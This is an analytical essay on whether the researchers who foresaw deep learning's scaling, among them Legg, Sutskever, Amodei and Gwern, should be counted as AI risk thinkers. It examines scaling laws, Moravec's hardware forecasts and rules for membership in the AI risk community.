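# Whether AI scaling pioneers at DeepMind and OpenAI count as AI risk thinkers

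## The claim that AI risk thinkers saw deep learning coming

During the 2010s, artificial intelligence (AI) began to improve much faster than most experts had expected. The improvement came mainly from deep learning, a method that trains large networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Some writers hold that the people who had long warned about dangerous AI saw this coming better than the experts did, and that their warnings therefore deserve more weight.

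Much of the evidence concerns four people. Shane Legg co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Gwern Branwen is an independent writer. All four have a reputation for seeing early how far large neural networks might go, and all four have taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously. If they count as AI risk thinkers, that group looks strikingly prescient. But Legg, Sutskever and Amodei were also professional machine learning researchers, so they can instead be counted as the field's own forecasters, whom it mostly ignored.

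Writers disagree about how to classify Amodei. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern put him among a handful of researchers whom the rest of the AI field had dismissed as fanatics. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj calls him an early "EA", a member of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good and took up AI risk as a cause. The blogger also credits "a small cadre of EAs" with working out scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power.

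### Neural networks, training and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the layer before it and computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is a fixed, simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights w and the offset b are adjustable, and researchers call all the adjustable numbers in a network its parameters. In a program that recognises photographs, the first layer receives the pixels and the last layer gives a score for each possible label.

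Training sets the parameters. They start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. The training program feeds in an example, measures the error L between the network's answer and the right one, and uses backpropagation to work backwards from the last layer to the first and find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts each weight by a small step that reduces the error, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many steps the network may recognise a cat, even though nobody has written rules for doing so. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. It needs a lot of compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system.

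The idea behind deep learning is much older than its success. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history from the Computer History Museum, dates the first simple neural networks to the late 1950s and reports that AI researchers had largely rejected them by the early 1970s. Cognitive scientists revived them in the 1980s as connectionism. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train a network with several layers, but for another 25 years neural networks could not consistently beat rival methods. They needed far more data, which the web eventually supplied, and cheap parallel calculation, which graphics chips provided.

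### AlexNet and GPT-3

AlexNet brought those ingredients together in 2012. Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Hinton. It had 60 million parameters, and Krizhevsky trained it in a bedroom at his parents' house on two graphics cards with a launch price of about $500 each. They entered it in a contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, in which programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, an error rate more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. A network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had won four image contests the year before, but on smaller datasets, and this had changed little in computer vision research. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading papers in computer vision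 used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

The other usual reference point is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a network with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all its parameters for every word. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, most of it from the internet. Amodei and Sutskever are the last two names on the paper, a position that usually goes to senior researchers.

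Earlier language models generally needed thousands of labelled examples and further training for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead included a few worked examples in the text they gave GPT-3 and left its parameters unchanged. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was as good as the best result from models specially trained to answer such questions from memory. The team also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. On most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size, and larger models often gained more from the examples. Some tests of logical inference and reading comprehension remained hard even for the largest model.

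Training GPT-3 took at least 190,000 times as many operations as training AlexNet. Gwern gives GPT-3's training as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²³. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two cards, each capable of at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, for a total of at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

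A forecaster could be right about AlexNet and wrong about GPT-3. In 2010 it was unclear whether deep networks would work well at all. By 2019 it was clear that they did, and the argument had moved to the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple networks become generally intelligent mainly through more size, data and compute. GPT-3 did not immediately settle that argument. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that many readers scoffed at the expense and the modest gains on standard tests, and that half a year later researchers were hurrying to explain how they had predicted it all along. Such claims are poor evidence of foresight without a dated record.

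### The claim in Ngo's and Matthews's versions

Richard Ngo's *Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (2023), an essay on a decade of progress in images, games, language and science, states the claim briefly. According to an AI-generated abstract of the essay, most experts failed to anticipate the speed of this progress, and those who forecast it correctly often also warn about existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means an AI able to do roughly any cognitive task a person can, and an existential risk is a threat of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The abstract does not name any of these experts or forecasters.

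Ngo is also hard to classify. On the podcast Manifold, he describes reading, while still at school, LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. He later worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and then as an in-house futurist at OpenAI.

Ngo's claim is about the people who foresaw fast progress, many of whom also warned. It does not give the share of people who warned that had foreseen fast progress, which a reader needs in order to decide how far to trust the next warning. Suppose that ten people foresaw the progress and six of them warned of catastrophe. The record of those who warned would be excellent if there were only eight of them and poor if there were two hundred, but Ngo's claim would be true in both cases. As summarised, the claim also sets no date for the warning, so a person who forecast the progress in 2010 and started to warn in 2023 would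 count in its favour.

Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, defends a particular circle of people. In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, went to an effective altruism conference, was taken aback by how much of the talk was about AI, and wrote an article for the news site Vox worrying that the movement was taking a wrong turn. The 2026 post retracts that view and recalls meeting Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews writes that they staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important and were right. Most computer scientists did not expect deep learning to scale as far as it has. Matthews now trusts this community "much, much more".

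That is a strong conclusion to draw from a fairly modest achievement. According to Matthews, these people shared in 2015 "an openness to the idea that AI could prove hugely important" and would probably improve quickly. Openness is much weaker than a forecast. If AI had stalled for twenty years, people who had merely thought rapid progress possible would not have been wrong. The idea also did not commit anyone to a view about neural networks, since a person could expect powerful AI to come from a quite different method.

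The forecasts Matthews cites in the post reflect good judgement about AI, but they came too late to show who saw deep learning coming. They were made four years or more after GPT-3, when large companies were already spending heavily on scaling. He praises the predictions about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts from the same milieu, made at the end of 2024. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Spending that year was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews concedes that such speculation can also go badly wrong, citing the record of the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists.

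None of the four disputed people appears in the post. Askell does, and she also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so someone could belong to both groups over a career.

Matthews discloses in the post that he works for Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy (*2025 Letter from the CEO*), which is part of the same community. His praise for that community's judgement is therefore also indirect praise for his employer's. But he is also admitting an error, having previously criticised the community in print.

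One commenter on the copy of *The AI people have been right a lot* that Matthews posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on April 15, 2026, took the argument further than Matthews did. The commenter wrote that the AI safety community was right about AI progress itself and had, if anything, been too pessimistic about its speed. The commenter had once thought it ludicrous to expect AGI by 2047. This version of the claim is about forecasting, and readers could check it against what members of the community wrote at the time.

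The other half of the comparison, that experts missed what happened, is less certain than either Ngo or Matthews suggests. *Language models surprised us*, an article on the same forum, draws on forecasting competitions held in 2021 and 2022 and concludes that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised both machine learning researchers and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such competitions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examines a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their combined answers "just right". Both findings can be true, because a group can be well calibrated across many tasks and still miss a leap in one of them. Neither covers the years before AlexNet. On whether experts should have known, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that even in hindsight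 he can find no principle from which he should have predicted the outcome.

### Gwern's list and the four disputed people

Looking back from 2020, Gwern writes that nobody in 2010 would have predicted the decade that followed, apart from "a few diehard connectionists" such as Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei. In 1998 Moravec, a roboticist, extrapolated the falling price of hardware and expected affordable computing power to rival a human brain in the 2020s. Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose Swiss laboratory won image contests a year before AlexNet. Sutskever helped to build both AlexNet and GPT-3, Legg co-founded DeepMind, and Amodei was a leader of the GPT-3 work.

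Gwern groups the five by a shared belief about neural networks and doesn't claim that they belonged to a community concerned with AI risk. Gwern contrasts them with "the rest of the AI community", which places them inside the field, at its unfashionable edge. Moravec and Schmidhuber would fit badly in a group of worriers anyway, since both have looked forward to machines overtaking humanity with much more enthusiasm than alarm. The list is therefore good support for the view that most of the field was wrong while a few of its members were right. For it to support the people who warned about AI, someone has to show that Legg, Sutskever and Amodei belong with them.

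Legg has the longest record of both forecasting and warning. He published forecasts of human-level AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and he warned early that such a system could be dangerous.

Sutskever believed as a student that neural networks would improve with more data, according to Hsu, and persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015. His most prominent work on keeping very capable AI under control began in 2023, long after the ImageNet project that made him well known.

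Amodei worked on both scaling and safety at OpenAI and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Another commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* writes that most of Anthropic's founders were deeply involved in effective altruism and the rationalist community around LessWrong, and thinks this is plausibly why they took AI seriously enough to start the company. If that is true of Amodei, the community can claim some credit, but how much depends on whether he became involved before he believed in scaling.

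Gwern has long contributed to LessWrong, so the connection with people who worried about AI is easy to show. It is harder to show that Gwern saw deep learning coming. Gwern is not on the list, and admits in the 2020 essay to having been "highly skeptical" of the scaling hypothesis's advocates between 2004 and 2010, and to having suspected, shortly before GPT-3 appeared, that the gains from scale were tailing off.

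## What counts as having foreseen scaling

Gwern's list of people who foresaw the AI progress of the 2010s includes both Moravec, who extrapolated the price of computers, and Amodei, who helped build GPT-3, but they were right about different things. Someone who "foresaw scaling" may have predicted a date for human-level AI, held the scaling hypothesis, measured a scaling law or made a scaling bet, and may have done any one of these without the others.

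### Dates, hypotheses, laws and bets

A date forecast names a year by which AI will match people at most mental work, or gives a probability for each of several years. It fails if the year passes and no such system exists. That failure counts heavily against a forecaster who gave a 95% chance by 2025, but only slightly against one who gave 50%. A date forecast also doesn't commit the forecaster to a method, so it can come out right for reasons the forecaster never considered.

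The scaling hypothesis is about how to build advanced AI and includes no date. In the strong form, size, data and compute are nearly enough to produce more sophisticated behaviour, which Gwern argues is the easiest way for a large network to do well on all its data. In the weak form, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind in 2020, compute matters greatly, but researchers must still invent the right algorithms and assemble something like a mammal's brain, module by module.

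The strong and weak forms both predict that large networks will do impressive things, so AlexNet's success fits either. Their predictions differ when someone enlarges a simple design and adds nothing else. The strong form is wrong if the resulting system's abilities level off well short of a person's, and the weak form is wrong if the system becomes an AGI.

Researchers can test some predictions about scaling long before anyone builds an AGI. One such test is LAMBADA, in which a language model must supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues report that other researchers had seen a doubling of model size improve the best recent scores by only 1.5%, and had concluded that growth by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". That claim failed on LAMBADA when GPT-3, at ten times the size of the previous record holder, raised the best score by 8 points, to 76%, and reached 86%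 when the prompt included worked examples.

A scaling law is narrower than the scaling hypothesis. It is a curve fitted to past measurements, and it fails if the results for the next, larger model don't fall on that curve. Researchers can measure a scaling law without believing anything about AGI.

A person or company makes a scaling bet by committing money, staff or a career on the assumption that scaling will work. Because the bet is an action, it can't be true or false, and the bettor may privately think it is more likely to fail than succeed.

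### The formula for GPT-3

Gwern takes this scaling law from the GPT-3 paper:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the compute used in training, in petaflop/s-days, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss on that token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. L is the average over many tokens, and it would be zero if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 1.

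For GPT-3, C was 3,640, so the loss is 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048), or about 1.73. That corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.73), or about 18%, for the right token, roughly what it would be if five or six candidates were equally likely.

Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%, wherever on the curve one starts. Halving the loss takes nearly two million times the compute.

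Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter. GPT-3's new abilities therefore came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern suggests.

### How researchers measured the curves

A team at the Chinese company Baidu measured such curves more than two years before GPT-3. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of graphics-chip time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on datasets that about doubled in size at each step. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Most earlier theory had suggested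 −0.5 or −1, which would have meant much faster gains. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

The Baidu team wanted to set accuracy targets, decide when more data was worth having, and plan computer systems, all to make better products. A company could use the results this way without having an opinion about AGI. The team also cited earlier measurements, including a 2001 study of a language task and a 2016 speech-recognition paper by Amodei and others.

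*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on the type of network that GPT-3 uses. The team, which was mostly from OpenAI and included Amodei, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed separate power laws in the number of parameters, the amount of data and compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

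In January 2020, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues published a formula for predicting a model's loss from its training compute, L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050. It gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3's compute, which makes it the nearest thing to a successful numerical forecast of that model. They also showed that their formulas had to fail at some point, because if compute grew as they recommended, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 was already within that range, but Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from the curve after extending it by two orders of magnitude.

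Kaplan and colleagues were less successful with their practical advice. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. OpenAI built GPT-3 along these lines, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and data. All three indicated that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as much of each.

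Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the schedule for shrinking the training steps. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. To test the new advice, Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on many tests, including exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann's team reported.

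The OpenAI researchers were right that larger models would keep improving but wrong about how best to use the compute. They were also extrapolating a pattern they could not explain. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

### Loss and abilities

A lower loss means a model predicts text better. Brown and colleagues found that models with lower loss also did better on a broad range of language tasks. But the loss curve doesn't show which ability will appear at which model size.

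A forecaster who had the formula in advance could not have used it to predict how much better GPT-3 would be at arithmetic, or that it would be unable to spell words backwards. The second-largest model in the GPT-3 paper had 13 billion parameters and trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, so GPT-3 took about 13 times as much compute. According to the formula, the extra compute should lower the loss by about 12%. The smaller model got two-digit addition and subtraction right half the time and harder arithmetic right less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions. None of the models in the paper could spell a word backwards.

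Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss may not show which abilities a model will gain, just as decades of smooth economic growth may not show which inventions produced it. In 2020, Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of".

OpenAI later forecast one ability fairly well. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting the curve L = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest and sorting the rest into six groups by difficulty. These predictions were good for most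 groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities remained hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Someone who said in 2019 that language models would keep getting better at predicting text foresaw less than someone who said the models would learn to add or write programs.

### Moravec's forecast of 1998

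In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) forecast a date without using a scaling law or making a scaling bet. He started from the retina because robot vision programs already did similar work. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

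Some supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of that figure in 1998, but they cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for other work. Moravec expected machines with human abilities to become economical only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance was by then doubling every year, and he concluded that home computers would reach the required power before 2030.

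AlexNet offers a rough check of Moravec's hardware forecast. Its two graphics cards cost about $1,000 at launch and could together do at most 3.2 × 10¹² operations a second, about 3% of Moravec's target. Five more doublings would close the gap, and even at a slow three years each, they would take only from 2012 to 2027. An operation on a graphics card isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the forecast was clearly good.

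However, it was a forecast about hardware. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date when robot brains start to rival human intelligence. Moravec also did not hold the strong scaling hypothesis. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that many AI researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge, not speed, in which case faster computers would not help much. Moravec replied that computing power set the pace for the time being, though intelligence would also need a vast store of knowledge. In the same exchange, he wrote that designs more specialised than neural networks "seem to be much superior for robots", which fits poorly with Gwern's description of him as a diehard connectionist.

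A forecast can also get the date right even if its reasoning is badly wrong. Anders Sandberg's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain was a hundred times higher than Moravec's. If computing power doubles every year, that difference moves the date by only about seven years. Large errors of this kind have little effect on forecasts that rest on exponential growth, so an accurate date is weak evidence that the forecaster understood how AI would work.

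### Tests for credit

A forecaster deserves credit for foreseeing scaling if they published the prediction, or at least wrote it down where others could see it, before the evidence was in. Recalling it later is not enough. The record needs a date, and the prediction has to be specific enough to be proven wrong.

Moravec's hardware forecast passes easily. It specifies a quantity, a price and a deadline, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) advertised the paper in *ANNOUNCEMENT* on March 23, 1998. The compute formula of Kaplan and colleagues also passes as a forecast of loss. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 do slightly worse, because the company registered its programming predictions before training ended but published them only afterwards, when it already knew that they had succeeded.

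What counts as "before the evidence was in" depends on the claim. For deep learning itself, the cut-off is AlexNet. From the end of 2017, the Baidu study gave its readers good reason to expect steady gains from more data. Anyone who predicted in 2021 that language models would keep improving with size was extrapolating from a published graph.

Moravec's wrong predictions have to count too. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in 1974 that a trillion operations a second would match the brain, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an early essay of his, raised the possibility of human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the mid-1980s he had moved the date to 2020 or 2030, and between 1974 and 1998 he increased a hundredfold his estimate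 of the computing power needed to match the brain. The early dates assumed enormous spending that never came, but someone who reads only the 1998 paper will still think him a more reliable forecaster than he was.

These tests are hard for early believers in neural networks to pass. Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, asks which graph a reasonable person should have believed before the boom, and can't remember one. Researchers could find the right techniques only by running many failed experiments, and nobody would pay for those until computers became very cheap. A connectionist in the 1990s could not have written down a scaling law for GPT-3, because the measurements did not exist. Such a person may deserve credit for a correct general belief, but less than for a precise forecast. When the written record is this thin, how people spent their time and money is important evidence.

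### Whether a bet is evidence of foresight

A company that bets on scaling may help bring about what it predicts. In 2020 Gwern described OpenAI as making a "startup-like bet" that the scaling hypothesis was true. If such a company raises money and builds an enormous network, enormous networks exist partly because the company expected them to. Similarly, a laboratory that predicts AGI by a certain year and spends billions of dollars to meet the deadline is partly announcing a plan. Moravec had no such influence over the price of chips, although he noted that chip companies treated the usual rate of doubling as a target to beat.

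Enough money can ensure that a large system gets built without ensuring that it works. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec gives the example of the CM-2, a supercomputer with 4,096 small processors that several AI laboratories received. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on one and never got more than about twice the speed of the computer on his desk. Other users had the same experience, and the machines stood mostly idle. OpenAI could pay for GPT-3's compute, but that didn't guarantee that the loss would stay on the curve, so that part of the bet was a real test of a belief about the world.

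A company that bets on scaling has some influence over the outcome, because it can keep adjusting a method until it works and choose which results to publish. OpenAI says in the GPT-4 report that a large part of the project went into making training behave predictably at different sizes, so the accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss was partly a result of engineering.

Defenders of bets usually reply that betting takes more sacrifice than talking. Anybody can say that neural networks will change the world, but a researcher who spends years on them gives up other work. This is a good reason to take bets seriously as evidence of sincere belief, but how strong a belief they show depends on the odds. Suppose a bettor loses S if scaling fails, gains W if it works, and puts the chance of success at p. The bet is worth making on average if pW > (1 − p)S, which means p > S/(S + W). If the gain would be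 19 times the loss, any chance above 5% is enough, so a founder can rationally stake a company on an idea that will probably fail.

OpenAI also had little to lose by betting on scaling. In Gwern's account, it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, since DeepMind had Google's money and far more staff. If scaling had failed, OpenAI would have trailed DeepMind, as it would have anyway. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at roughly $5 million, a modest sum. People also mostly remember the bets that succeeded, and researchers who staked their careers on other ideas in the same years may have been just as sincere.

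A bet on scaling is most useful as evidence when the person who made it also explained it at the time. Without an explanation, it is easy to read too much into the bet. For example, a student who spends a year training a large network to label photographs has shown that they believe large networks are useful for that task. We would need a separate statement from the same period to show that the student also expected AGI.

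## What makes someone an AI risk thinker

A dated record can show that a forecast was right but not which group deserves the credit. Geoffrey Hinton supervised AlexNet in 2012 and became a prominent voice warning about AI in 2023. Anyone who sorts forecasters by their present opinions will count AlexNet as a success for the people who worry about AI. A membership rule, meaning a stated test with a date attached, avoids that mistake, but several rules are plausible and they often give different results for the same person.

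### Ideas and ties

An AI risk thinker is someone who has seriously argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whatever their job or social circle. The AI risk community is a social network, so membership depends on ties to it rather than on ideas. It grew up around LessWrong, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the AI-focused part of effective altruism, and the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

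Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good both have a claim to be AI risk thinkers, but they could not have belonged to the AI risk community because they wrote decades before the Singularity Institute began to operate in Silicon Valley in 2005. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, recounts that Wiener, the father of cybernetics, thought powerful computers would be difficult to manage or even predict. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

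Descriptions of the AI safety community tend to combine shared ideas with social ties. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, define it by shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They study it through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, defines it almost entirely by shared concerns. He writes that the community has no "card-carrying members" and that its boundary keeps whatever shape the last person gave it. His definition includes people who expect AI only to worsen existing social or political problems, so someone mainly worried about unemployment might qualify.

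Matthews's claim needs evidence about people with ties to the community, while Ngo's needs evidence about people who warn about AI risk, with or without such ties.

### Belief and publication

Under a belief rule, an AI risk thinker is anyone who regards an AI catastrophe as a serious possibility. This rule fits the claim about foresight well, because that claim concerns how people thought, not where they worked. But someone has to decide what "serious" means. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The "concerned" participants put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%. Those groups are easy to tell apart, but a person who says 2% is harder to place, because that estimate is about 17 times the skeptics' and a tenth of the concerned group's.

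Beliefs are also hard to observe. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. If belief alone made someone an AI risk thinker, any of them who privately thought catastrophe likely enough would count, even if they had never mentioned it to a colleague. A survey can identify such people only when it is conducted, so a new one can't establish what researchers believed in 2010.

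A publication rule requires the person to have argued in public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Articles and forum posts are dated and anyone can read them, so the evidence for membership meets the same standard as the evidence for the forecast. But the rule misses people who had reasons to keep quiet. Bostrom told The New Yorker that academics had avoided the subject partly because they did not want to be mistaken for crackpots. An established machine learning researcher had more reputation to lose than an anonymous forum writer. The rule therefore probably classes some worried researchers as mainstream and makes AI risk thinkers look more like outsiders than they were.

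The rule also has to specify the harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a simple account of the field, on which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their work. That account may still be the better definition of the field. As a test for AI risk thinkers, it would be far too broad, because it would include someone who writes about biased hiring software but may never have considered whether AI could become more capable than people.

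### Affiliation, labels and reputation

Under an affiliation rule, a person is a member if the community's institutions employ or fund them, or if they take an active part in those institutions. Jobs and grants leave records, and the rule suits Matthews's claim, which is about a circle of people. The rule becomes unreliable when weak ties count.

Speaking at a conference is one such tie. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the speakers at an annual meeting that the institute founded in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's main founder, spoke there often, and Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010. James Randi, a magician who exposed fake psychics, also spoke that year. The 2012 speakers included Temple Grandin, an expert on animal behaviour, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts the warnings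 about AI, so an invitation shows only that the organisers found someone interesting.

A grant can be an equally weak tie to the community. In 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million in grants for academics who wanted to study AI safety, and Bostrom's institute helped evaluate the applications. A professor who won one of these grants might have shared Bostrom's fears or might just have needed money to pay a doctoral student. An affiliation rule works better if it requires a job at one of the community's institutions or several years of regular participation.

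Self-description doesn't entirely remove this guesswork, even though people know their own loyalties, because many people hold a view without adopting its label. Frazier gives examples from philosophy, journalism and biology. Labels also go in and out of favour. According to Ahmed and colleagues, money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, helped carry effective altruist ideas about AI into the mainstream in 2022, and FTX went bankrupt the same year. Someone who called themselves an effective altruist in 2021 might have stopped by 2023 without changing any opinion about AI.

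A recognition rule relies on what other people say. Observers can notice ties that a person plays down, and communities exist partly because their members recognise one another. But observers disagree, as Gwern and henryaj do about Amodei, and some have an interest in the answer. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post from 2023, notes that critics of the alignment community, which works on making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, had often pointed out how few modern machine learning experts endorsed it. Support from famous researchers made the community more credible. This gives it a reason to claim eminent scientists as its own, so recognition is better evidence if someone recorded it before the scientist's forecasts came true.

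### Where the forecast came from

An origin rule applies to the forecast as well as the forecaster, so a forecast counts in favor of AI risk thinkers only if it grew out of thinking about risk. Suppose someone tries to work out how dangerous AI might arise, concludes that the main obstacle is a shortage of compute, and publishes a forecast on that basis. If the forecast proves accurate, worrying about risk helped that person get it right.

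Only this rule tests whether worrying about AI makes people better at forecasting it. It is also the hardest to apply, because people seldom record where their ideas came from and may not know. Forecasts can also cause worry, since a researcher who comes to expect powerful AI within ten years has a new reason to worry about it. Foresight and worry could therefore often occur together even if worry never improved a forecast.

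### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quotes, he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had previously thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. His work on backpropagation was 37 years old by then, and AlexNet was 11. Counting him as an AI risk thinker because of his 2023 interviews means crediting the group with research he did before he held the views he expressed in them.

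Hinton's research on neural networks did not come from worrying about AI either. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* quotes him explaining that his father was a biologist and that symbolic reasoning did not seem to him to be at the core of biological intelligence. He therefore fails the origin rule for this work.

Hinton's concern about AI predates 2023, however. In 2015, a reporter from The New Yorker heard him talking to Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said that he was "in the camp that is hopeless" and expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also expected AI "no sooner than 2070". A loose belief rule would make Hinton an AI risk thinker by 2015, three years after AlexNet,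 but these remarks would not qualify him under a publication rule, because he made them at a reception and a journalist happened to print them.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, gave a fuller account of how he changed his mind. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of advanced AI. He understood the argument and thought it deserved attention, but he believed human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and carried on with his work. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a month or two its command of language impressed him. By summer 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

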